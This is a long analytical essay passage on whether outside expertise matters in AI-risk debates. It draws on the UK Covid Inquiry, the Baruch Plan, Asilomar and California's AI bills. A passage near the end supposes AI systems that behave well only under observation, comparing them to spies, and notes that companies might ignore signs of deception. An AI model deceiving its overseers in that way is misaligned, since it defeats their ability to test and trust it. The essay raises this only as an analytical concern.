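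In *Did LessWrong call covid 19 early? No*, Yarrow checked the dates and concluded that the community's success was a myth. On 2 February, the New York Times reported that many leading infectious-disease experts thought a pandemic was likely. LessWrong users did not sound seriously worried in their posts until the second half of the month. On 25 February, the CDC warned Americans that disruption to daily life might be severe, and San Francisco declared a state of emergency. The next day, Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine. Falkovich's essay came out on 27 February.

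However, publication dates don't show when people began to worry. A LessWrong reader who later reviewed the essay notes that Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares on 17 February, before most of that month's fall in the market. A reader of Yarrow's post had heard that some rationalists foresaw an American lockdown and chose whom they wanted to be locked down with. Such stories may be true, but people are more likely to remember and retell correct predictions than wrong ones.

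The LessWrong reviewer also read the New York Times's February coverage. The newspaper ran 85 articles on the virus in the first week, but the reviewer thought only two contained the most important facts, which were the likelihood of a pandemic and the possibility of spread without symptoms. By the last week of the month, many articles said that a pandemic was coming. The reviewer thought the essay roughly matched the newspaper's coverage that week, and that its main use was to give readers permission to act. That permission had some value when, as Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* complains, parts of the media were mocking people who raised the alarm.

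Specialists recognised the threat earlier than outsiders did. Windows on Theory compares tweets from an Imperial College institute with those of Robin Hanson, the economist whom Ezra Klein named among the rationalists. On 25 January, Imperial estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others on average. Hanson correctly saw in early February that the virus would spread widely, but he told readers nothing they couldn't have learned from the experts. On 14 February he proposed deliberately infecting paid volunteers. The comparison covers only one group and one person, and its author chose both.

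The rationalists were probably ahead of most of the public and behind the best specialists. They deserve credit for noticing which experts to believe while other experts and some newspapers were reassuring people. But a confident forecast about AI and politics might require a different skill, working out an answer that a whole field has missed.

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine and public health, gave a similar verdict from inside effective altruism. In an April 2020 interview that Yarrow quotes, he said that many effective altruists had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts, but that much of their discussion was infuriating to people who knew the subject. They had rediscovered problems covered in most epidemiology textbooks, such as the difficulty of estimating a fatality rate while many patients have yet to recover or die. They also accused the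 British government of overlooking points that its scientific advisers, in Lewis's reading of their papers, had considered weeks earlier.

Lewis's complaint about masks is less convincing in hindsight. He objected that people were confidently recommending cloth masks without mentioning a trial in which health workers with cloth masks did worse than a control group. He acknowledged that many workers in the control group wore medical masks, so the trial couldn't show whether cloth masks did harm. The amateurs he was correcting had skipped the literature, and his request for caution was fair. But he also said that the virus spread mostly by contact, an error common among specialists in his field. Later research found that contact with contaminated surfaces played a small part.

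Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited the rationalists with persuading him that British policy had to change. Yarrow doubts his account, because hundreds of scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures in mid-March, more than two weeks after Falkovich's essay. Another reader adds that the rationalists' influence on Cummings shows that he was reading them, and that other people may have said the same things earlier or better. The rationalists may have affected policy, but their influence doesn't measure their accuracy.

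The rationalists also disagreed with one another. Under Falkovich's essay, one commenter was more than 90% confident that readers would encounter the virus within a year or two, but expected society's overreaction to do more harm than the disease. Another started an argument about values by writing that millions of deaths would be "kind of 'meh'", since air pollution already killed that many people each year in fast-growing economies. A reply objected that growth, unlike a pandemic, brings food and health care in return. Someone could quote the same page as evidence that the rationalists were prescient, complacent or callous.

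A count of what the community got right and wrong would be better evidence than a few remembered posts, but none has turned up. The closest is Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, in which Scott Alexander scored twenty predictions that he, Zvi Mowshowitz and a LessWrong member called Bucky had made in April 2020. Most were about the pandemic, though a few were about the election or Alexander's own life. Guessing 50% every time would earn zero points, and a perfect record would earn about 14. Alexander and Bucky scored below zero. Mowshowitz, who had seen Alexander's answers first, scored barely above zero after a late change to the grading.

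The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct prediction at 90% earns 0.59 points and a wrong one loses 1.61, so a forecaster needs nearly three correct predictions to offset each wrong one. All three gave at least an 80% chance that the presidential election would be decided quickly, but the result took days. They also gave about a 90% chance that the San Francisco area's lockdown would end by November. Alexander judged that it hadn't, although the other two thought the question was ambiguous. Twenty questions are too few to rank the three men, let alone their community. Still, people who had studied overconfidence for years made some of the same mistakes as the experts. A month earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), Alexander had labelled his confidence "very weak" and told readers not to let his post overrule government agencies or their own common sense.

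## Which disciplines pandemic advice lacked, and whether the comparison with AI holds

Forecasting records show how often pandemic experts were wrong, but not whether people from other fields would have corrected them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is more useful on that second question because it can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. In July 2024 its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published a report on the years before the pandemic, and in November 2025 she published another on the government's decisions during it.

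### What the planners did not ask

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling infectious disease, had planned for outbreaks of a few hundred cases. Planners had given little thought to whether measures such as lockdowns would work.

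Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Two witnesses rejected the explanation: Jenny Harries, who ran the agency that replaced Public Health England, and Claas Kirchhelle, the inquiry's expert on public health structures. Hallett thought groupthink was partly to blame, but pointed out that the word only describes an outcome, which still needs an explanation.

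Her evidence suggests that one cause was that expert committees mostly answered the questions officials sent them. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked it to plan for any pandemic except influenza, although its members could have done so. The virologist Wendy Barclay said that her committee on new respiratory viruses had no time to consider the unexpected because set tasks filled its agenda. A historian or economist on that committee would probably have spent the meetings on the same tasks.

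Hallett also found that the advice leaned too heavily on biomedical science and included no comparable advice on social and economic effects. She gives a good example of what a non-expert can add. In a 2016 exercise simulating a severe flu pandemic, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives. He refused, partly because he thought a health secretary should not usually make such a decision. Officials then wrote new rules for making it.

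But Hunt also admitted that ministers had put far too little effort into understanding the danger or challenging the consensus. Politicians had been in charge of preparedness all along, so including them does not guarantee good judgement. Oliver Letwin, another former minister, thought it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists, but regretted not asking whether they had considered the right questions.

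Hallett recommended that governments regularly use red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. She wanted them to include both specialists in the subject and people who know little about it but are good at critical thinking. She also called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

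### Who sat on SAGE

During the pandemic, scientific advice reached the government mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) reports that SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and that more than 350 scientists contributed. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chose the first participants with SAGE's secretariat. These participants came from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science.

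Vallance admitted that those choosing the experts tended to pick people they already knew. One modeller complained that epidemiologists from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SAGE's modelling group, which he thought made its advice less robust. The Scottish government's own advisory group had no specialists in health economics or ethics. Whitty warned that a much larger committee would have less time to debate the science. Hallett accepted this, but recommended a register of willing experts, filled through open applications, so that officials would not have to rely on their contacts in an emergency.

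The modellers also made a political judgement they were poorly placed to make. John Edmunds, a member of the group, said it was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. The government imposed one on 23 March 2020. The modellers knew how to do the calculations but didn't prioritise them because they misjudged what the government would do. This is probably the closest parallel in the British record to the complaint about AI safety. An experienced politician might have told them to do the calculations anyway, although ministers may not have known in early March what they would accept either.

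SAGE's minutes presented a consensus and left out minority opinions, which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse thought gave ministers too few options. He belonged to the modelling group but told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had attended no SAGE meetings, so he wasn't describing SAGE's debates at first hand. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends the method, arguing that a clear summary of scientific knowledge can include uncertainty without suppressing dissent.

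Hallett mostly agreed with the defence. Reaching a consensus took two days at most, and without one, a prime minister faced with several opinions would probably have asked which scientist to believe. But she wanted future minutes to record how confident the group was and why it was uncertain. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have done this from the beginning. A confidence rating would have been an easy improvement and wouldn't have required any new disciplines.

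### Economic advice that nobody could check

SAGE did not consider the economic effects of the disease or of the measures against it, and there was no equivalent group of economists. Robert Harrison, an official who had come from national security, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that this surprised him. In his old field, the Joint Intelligence Committee combined different kinds of evidence into one assessment for ministers, but domestic policy had nothing similar.

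The government relied on the Treasury instead. According to Hallett, the Treasury had no existing model of how a pandemic would affect the economy, and it never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or of not having one. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns, especially about how people would behave. This was a real difficulty, but Hallett notes the Treasury did not use SAGE's group of behavioural scientists.

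In September 2020, ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing paper told the chancellor that this would be catastrophic for the economy and advised him to push back strongly. The paper did not analyse the economic damage that more infections would cause without a lockdown. Cowen says that the risk of building AI must likewise be compared with the risk of not building it. The briefing paper left out this kind of comparison while arguing against a precaution, so people who oppose precautions can make this mistake as well as people who favour them.

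The Treasury is among the most influential government departments, and economic concerns weighed heavily in the decision to relax restrictions in England that summer. But the government did not publish the economic advice, although it did publish SAGE's papers after an early period of secrecy. The public could therefore see only part of the reasoning, and outside economists couldn't correct the economic advice. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish economic and social advice as well as scientific advice in future emergencies.

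### Engineers and the airborne question

The clearest case of a neglected discipline is aerosol science, the study of fine particles suspended in air. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization declared that the virus was not airborne. Aerosol scientists knew it was wrong to treat particles wider than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that soon fall to the ground, as infection-control guidance usually did at the time.

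In still air, small particles fall at a speed roughly proportional to the square of their diameter. A water droplet 5 micrometres wide falls at about 0.75 millimetres a second, so it takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. One that is 50 micrometres wide falls a hundred times as fast, but still takes about 20 seconds, and moving air can carry it some distance in that time. Only at around 100 micrometres does a droplet fall that far in a few seconds. The guidance had therefore set the boundary about twenty times too low.

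In early April 2020, the physicist Lidia Morawska and 35 other specialists urged the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. The organisation arranged a meeting but did not change its advice. Some participants later told the New York Times that a few strong supporters of handwashing had dominated the discussion.

Britain brought engineers into its advisory system fairly early. Catherine Noakes, who chaired SAGE's Environment and Modelling Group (EMG), is a mechanical engineer who had studied how air carries pathogens through buildings, according to her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The group existed by 28 April 2020, when the public-health researcher Harry Rutter joined at her invitation (*Witness Statement of Professor Harry Rutter*, 2023). On 23 July, SAGE considered *Role of aerosol transmission in COVID-19* (2020), a paper by EMG and the respiratory-virus committee, NERVTAG.

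The public message changed much more slowly. In September 2020, the government's slogan was "Hands, Face, Space", which was memorable but left out ventilation, one of the cheapest precautions. The government added "Fresh Air" in March 2021, eight months after the paper and after the worst of the second wave. The slogan was only part of the government's communication, and officials had given some advice about ventilation before then.

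Hospital guidance had a similar problem. According to Garden Court North Chambers' summary of the inquiry's third report, *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 3 report*, the guidance assumed the virus spread through contact and droplets, failed properly to consider aerosols, and put staff and patients at unnecessary risk. A campaign group for healthcare workers went further in *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, a statement on the British Occupational Hygiene Society's website, and said that those responsible had ignored expert evidence. It is hard to say how many infections better guidance would have prevented, partly because hospitals were short of the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles.

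Engineers on a committee therefore also needed influence over the people who wrote the hospital guidance and the slogans. *In an Age of Anti-Intellectualism, What is the Value of Expertise?*, by the bioethicists Pilkington, Caplan and Parsi (2025), defends greater but prudent deference to experts, partly because experts check one another's claims. That is usually a good reason, but it is weaker when the people who could find the mistake work in another field. Infection-control specialists, for example, could review each other's guidance for years without questioning the 5-micrometre boundary.

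Noakes also acknowledged the limits of her own field in a 2025 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She wrote that fluid dynamics can show how people produce virus-carrying particles and how air moves in buildings, but cannot explain disease transmission on its own. For example, a physicist can calculate how long a particle stays in the air but not how often someone who breathes it in becomes ill. Ballantyne recommends that trespassers make conditional claims like Noakes's.

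The 5-micrometre boundary is an example of the kind of faulty step that critics of AI safety need to find in the AI-risk argument.

### Macedo and Lee on dissent and trade-offs

The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee criticize the pandemic response more broadly in *In Covid's Wake* (2025), which is mainly about the United States. They argue that governments imposed long restrictions without seriously weighing the harms, and that universities, journalists and health officials treated reasonable critics as dangerous.

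Macedo and Lee point out that plans written before 2020 cast doubt on many of the measures governments later used. A 2019 WHO review of measures against pandemic influenza found that the evidence for most of them was weak, and advised against quarantining people who had been exposed to the virus. Macedo and Lee think officials set this caution aside in early 2020 without good enough new evidence to justify it.

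Macedo and Lee's main example of intolerance is the response to the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three epidemiologists proposed protecting vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, privately called the three fringe figures and asked for a devastating published rebuttal. In 2023, he said that public-health officials had tended to give infinite value to saving a life and no value to the harm that restrictions did to people's lives, work and schooling. His admission strongly supports the complaint about trade-offs, because he is one of the people Macedo and Lee criticise.

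Macedo and Lee's most disputed evidence compares American states. They found no significant difference in COVID-19 deaths between Democratic and Republican states before vaccines arrived, although Democratic states generally had stricter rules for longer. After vaccines arrived, Republican states, where fewer people were vaccinated, did worse.

Public-health researchers object that this comparison can't show that restrictions failed. The virus reached crowded north-eastern cities first, and many people there died before any rule could have helped. People in states with few rules also chose to stay at home when deaths rose, so behaviour differed less between states than laws did. And with only fifty states, a restriction could save a meaningful number of lives without producing a statistically significant difference. Critics also point to countries such as New Zealand, which kept the virus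 out until most people could get a vaccine, with very few deaths before then. Macedo and Lee can reply that most countries are not remote islands, but the example shows that strict measures could work in some places.

Critics also objected to the substance of the Great Barrington Declaration, which gave little detail on how to protect older people who lived with younger relatives or depended on carers. The hostile reception may therefore have been partly deserved, but that doesn't excuse an official for trying to discredit the authors before the public had heard their argument.

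Macedo and Lee are political scientists, so they are better qualified to discuss how institutions treated dissent than to judge whether lockdowns saved lives. Their complaint about dissent fits Britain less well. Hallett reports that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, met dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist on 20 September 2020. One of the dissenters, the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, had attended Cabinet Office discussions as early as April and kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November. Johnson heard their arguments, but the government still announced a second lockdown.

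Critics have faulted Hallett's own conclusions for similar reasons. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, called her report thorough but said it often took premises at face value. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused her of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Heneghan had opposed the policy and so had an interest in the verdict, but the complaint is relevant to how much the inquiry can prove. The inquiry is much better evidence of who advised whom than of how many people would have died under another policy.

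### What carries over to AI

The pandemic supports a limited version of the claim that AI-safety communities lack relevant knowledge. It shows that a capable group can miss something important because the people who understand it work in other fields. The useful outsiders were people whose skills filled a specific gap, such as engineers on airborne spread and economists on the cost of a lockdown. This is a good reason to ask political scientists about Carlsmith's premises on how institutions behave, but it doesn't show that AI-safety researchers have got those premises wrong.

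Pandemic planners also had many past cases to learn from, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. But past cases can mislead, as British planners found when they relied on influenza. SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2003, would have been a better guide to some aspects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who reassures people about AI by comparing it with electricity could also be relying on the wrong past case.

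The claim about overconfidence transfers better to AI. Pandemic forecasters found out within days or weeks how wrong they had been. AI researchers get quick answers about benchmark scores, but they may wait years to learn how a government responds to a serious accident. British experts who could draw on past epidemics were still overconfident, so people forecasting AI's effects on society should expect to be overconfident too.

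Feedback was not always enough to correct the advice during the pandemic either. Evidence of airborne spread accumulated for months before the British slogan changed, because someone with authority first had to accept that it counted. An AI company could be similarly slow to respond to signs of deception in its systems if its leaders have already decided that the systems are safe.

Many early mistakes in the pandemic came from too little concern, not from the kind of false alarm that Cowen's comparison suggests AI experts may be raising. According to the BBC, advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it. Vallance said scientists had been wrong to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. AI-safety researchers could fairly quote this against anyone who expects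 companies to correct problems as they appear.

Critics of the case for AI risk can also cite the pandemic. In autumn 2020, ministers used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. The scenarios described what might happen without countermeasures, but much of the press treated them as failed predictions when events turned out differently. Critics can say that frightening AI scenarios may influence policy in the same way before anyone has checked how likely they are. Since specialists have underestimated some epidemics and overestimated others, the direction of their mistakes in 2020 is very weak evidence of whether estimates of AI risk are too high or too low.

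The claim about standing transfers least well, because the two groups have different amounts of power. SAGE advised ministers who could close schools and make it illegal to visit a relative. Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticised the phrase because it hid that politicians had made the decisions. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) argues that the legitimacy of long school closures probably depends on whether the public can object.

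AI-safety researchers have influenced governments, but most of them hold no office and cannot order anyone to stop work on a model. Companies decide what to build, and voters did not choose the companies' leaders either. The pandemic's lesson about standing would be much more relevant if a government banned some AI research and claimed it was only following the experts. Ministers would then need to explain the ban's drawbacks and take responsibility for it.

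Financial interests also differ. Most of the scientists who advised the British government did so without pay and had little to gain financially from a lockdown. People on several sides of the AI dispute have jobs, shares or grants that depend on how seriously others take the risk.

The comparison with AI holds better for institutional loyalty. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, helped manage the health department while also advising ministers, and he told the inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was trying to wear two hats. Hallett recommended making the post independent and removing its management duties. A safety researcher at an AI company is in a similar position if they advise on whether a system is safe to release while working for the people who want to release it. Hallett's remedy would be harder to apply there, because the company can decide how much of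 the system an independent adviser sees.

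## What history and political experience show

Almost everyone in the AI dispute argues from history, and the pandemic is only one of the cases they use. In *Why Are All the Smart People So Bad at History?*, Westenberg accuses rationalists and effective altruists of doing this badly, by reducing history to models and forgetting that nobody can rerun the Russian Revolution with one detail changed. Westenberg expects the average longtermist to have an estimate of how likely the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was to cause nuclear war, but not to recognize the name of Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer usually credited with stopping his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo.

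The example is unfortunate because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Arkhipov its first annual award in 2017, nineteen years after his death. Westenberg also cites none of the arguments the essay mocks, so readers can't check how common they are. But the warning about reruns is sound, and it applies equally to people who cite the printing press as evidence that AI will turn out well.

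### From an old case to a new one

Anyone using history as evidence about AI has to pick a set of past cases, work out what caused their outcomes, and check whether the same causes are present now. People who draw bad analogies usually do only the first step.

Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, can be used to estimate the chance that rival powers will agree to control a dangerous technology. It puts the chance of success next time at (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). Someone who counts only the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control gets 1/3, or 33%. Someone else might add four successes: the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, the 1972 convention against biological weapons and the first strategic arms agreements, also of 1972. With four successes in five attempts, the estimate rises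 to 5/7, or 71%. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons convention on a huge scale, and counting that as a failure lowers the estimate to 4/7, or 57%. These differences come entirely from which historical cases are counted and how they are classified, with no new information about AI.

A past agreement is more informative about AI if we know why it worked. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests held partly because other countries could detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. If the ban depended on detection, it is encouraging about AI only if outsiders can detect a forbidden training run. Studying the history leads to that question, but computer scientists have to answer it.

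### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, telling its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). The plan drew on a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted, which proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every atomic activity with a military use. Baruch's version left mining and refining to private companies, added swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months. At the time, only the United States had any. In December, ten members voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.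 The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about AI. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so at least one institution central to the AI-safety community has funded serious historical research. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the plan's failure is a single observation and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they look mainly at how people behaved along the way.

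One obstacle was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs at the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what it kept secret about its research and its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Inspection was a related problem, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union.

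Both mechanisms probably carry over to AI. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to know what model a company is training there may also learn how to copy it. And if the leading country's slowdown and its rival's disclosures don't happen at the same time, whoever goes first takes most of the risk.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how secrecy kept bad forecasts from being challenged. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to use what it had. In public he said it could take up to twenty years to build a bomb. Few people challenged him, because people assumed he knew things they didn't. In September 1944, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, which was a much more accurate forecast. In 1948, a year before the Soviet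 test, Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar judgement about computer chips in November 2026, when he said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Modern chips may be much harder to make than a bomb, so Bessent could be right even though Groves was wrong. But Groves's mistake is a reason to ask whether Bessent's estimate depends on one scarce input, and whether anyone who disagrees has access to the same information.

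The atomic scientists predicted the arms race better than the general did, but they made a serious mistake in their own field. Oppenheimer's scheme relied on the mistaken belief that "denaturing" uranium fuel, by mixing it with another isotope, would let it run a power station but not a bomb. The politicians thought the scientists were naive about politics. The diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and President Truman kept Oppenheimer away from policy after one bad meeting. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and later regretted the choice.

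The professionals were not well informed either. In January 1946, American war planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year.

Better organisation would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail, including Stalin, who was committed to building his own bomb from August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. The lesson for an AI treaty is that good drafting achieves little if one side doesn't want the result.

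Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and early atomic technology. Governments owned the early atomic industry, while private companies build most AI. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but there has been no comparable AI disaster to learn from. Some differences make agreement on AI easier, since today's great powers know more about each other and their economies are less opposed.

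The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much a country gains from having more. Once a country can retaliate after any surprise attack, extra warheads add little, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, compares the Baruch Plan with the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to show that bitter rivals can cooperate. They did, but the first SALT agreements came 26 years after Baruch's speech, when each side had thousands of warheads and could retaliate after an attack. If that was why they agreed, rivals in AI may not have the same opportunity.

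Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes more modestly that a single powerful authority may be much less feasible than limited measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the body Oppenheimer had imagined, but it exists. This conclusion fits the record better than either despair or a call for world government.

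### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed and he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

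About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions in proportion to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits if someone fell ill, and several accounts say this made them more willing to accept rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

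Asilomar is the best precedent for researchers who stop before an accident, agree on rules and then carry on. It worked partly because the people who had to stop were few and mostly knew each other. Many depended on the same public funder, and by waiting some months they risked little except losing priority to rivals. The biologists' commercial interests mostly came later. These conditions are mostly missing in AI. Companies already had investors and competitors in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused in response.

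The science also differs, because a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory, while anyone who downloads an AI model can copy it indefinitely. The biologists' fears proved exaggerated, as critics of AI safety can fairly point out. But nobody knew that in 1975, and the precautions were a small enough burden to be sensible anyway.

The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which they understood best. In those same years the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that used the new methods. A voluntary agreement among scientists who publish their results did not constrain that programme.

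Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also objected that scientists had set the rules for themselves. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of local people, including a nurse, an engineer and a philosopher. After months of hearings, the panel let the work go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. In this small case, people from outside a field studied a technical question and gave an answer that most specialists could accept.

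### A danger with no precedent

One objection to all of these comparisons is that an AI system that seeks power would make plans, unlike uranium or bacteria. It would be a new kind of agent, so on this view no past case belongs to its reference class, and lessons from the 1940s are about a different kind of problem.

People who consider history relevant to AI risk usually argue that, although AI is new, the people around it are not. Carlsmith's serious-failure premise depends on how companies and governments respond to warnings, and there is a long record of how they have responded to past ones.

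This is right as long as the danger doesn't distort the information that institutions rely on. Regulators learned from reactor accidents because reactors don't behave differently under inspection. If AI systems can learn to behave well only when someone is watching, spies and fraudsters are a better comparison, and organisations handle them differently. An aviation regulator assumes that a part that passed its test will behave the same way in flight, while a counter-intelligence officer assumes that a spy has prepared for the interview. The record of counter-intelligence isn't very encouraging, since Groves ran the Manhattan Project under strict secrecy and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its results to Moscow.

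History is still useful when the agent is new, but the agent affects which history is relevant. Identifying the relevant history depends on a technical finding about deception that a historian can't supply.

### How California rewrote its AI bill

Politicians and officials claim a different kind of knowledge. They say they know which allies a proposal needs, whether anyone can enforce it and when to introduce it. California provides a rare test, because one legislator, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on catastrophic AI risk and both went to the same governor, Gavin Newsom. SB 1047, which AI-safety groups helped to write, passed the legislature in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed the second bill, SB 53, exactly a year later.

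| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
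| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalties | A percentage of the cost of training | $1 million per violation |

Wiener's first bill required companies to prevent a catastrophe, while his second mostly requires them to explain publicly how they intend to do so. He also kept whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power, which had supporters who cared little about extinction.

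Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a small model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. SB 53 hardly addresses this objection, since it still starts with a threshold for computation and then adds one for the developer's revenue. The biggest changes were to how much companies had to do and how easily a court could punish them. Someone who took the veto message literally would have written the wrong second bill, a mistake that a legislator would know to avoid and a researcher might not.

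Newsom had also appointed a group of experts, including a former state supreme court justice and a leading computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report used historical cases too, such as that of the tobacco companies that withheld evidence of harm. It recommended disclosure, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, all of which SB 53 includes. The timing had improved. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

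New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop that prohibition, reduce the fines and bring the act much closer to California's law. States have found it easier to legislate about harms that voters can already see. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and California and New York have passed rules for companion chatbots.

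SB 53 gives the state little power to improve a company's weak published framework, and no official can stop a release. An AI-safety researcher could therefore argue that the politicians made the bill passable by removing the parts that mattered. But SB 1047 was vetoed and so protected nobody. Incident reports could also give later legislators the record of warning shots they would need to justify a stricter law, though two governors' decisions are too few to predict whether they will use it.

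### Political predictions and the Chinese talks

Both sides have also made predictions about politics that we can now compare with events. In an essay on existential risk, Cowen (2023) wrote that he didn't think "any international cooperation options are on the table". His reason was that governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the UN work or stop the war in Ukraine.

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit at Bletchley Park. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly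 identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", as President Trump prefers.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted to ensure "that AI remains under human control", a broader statement that commits him to less than the agreement Bessent described.

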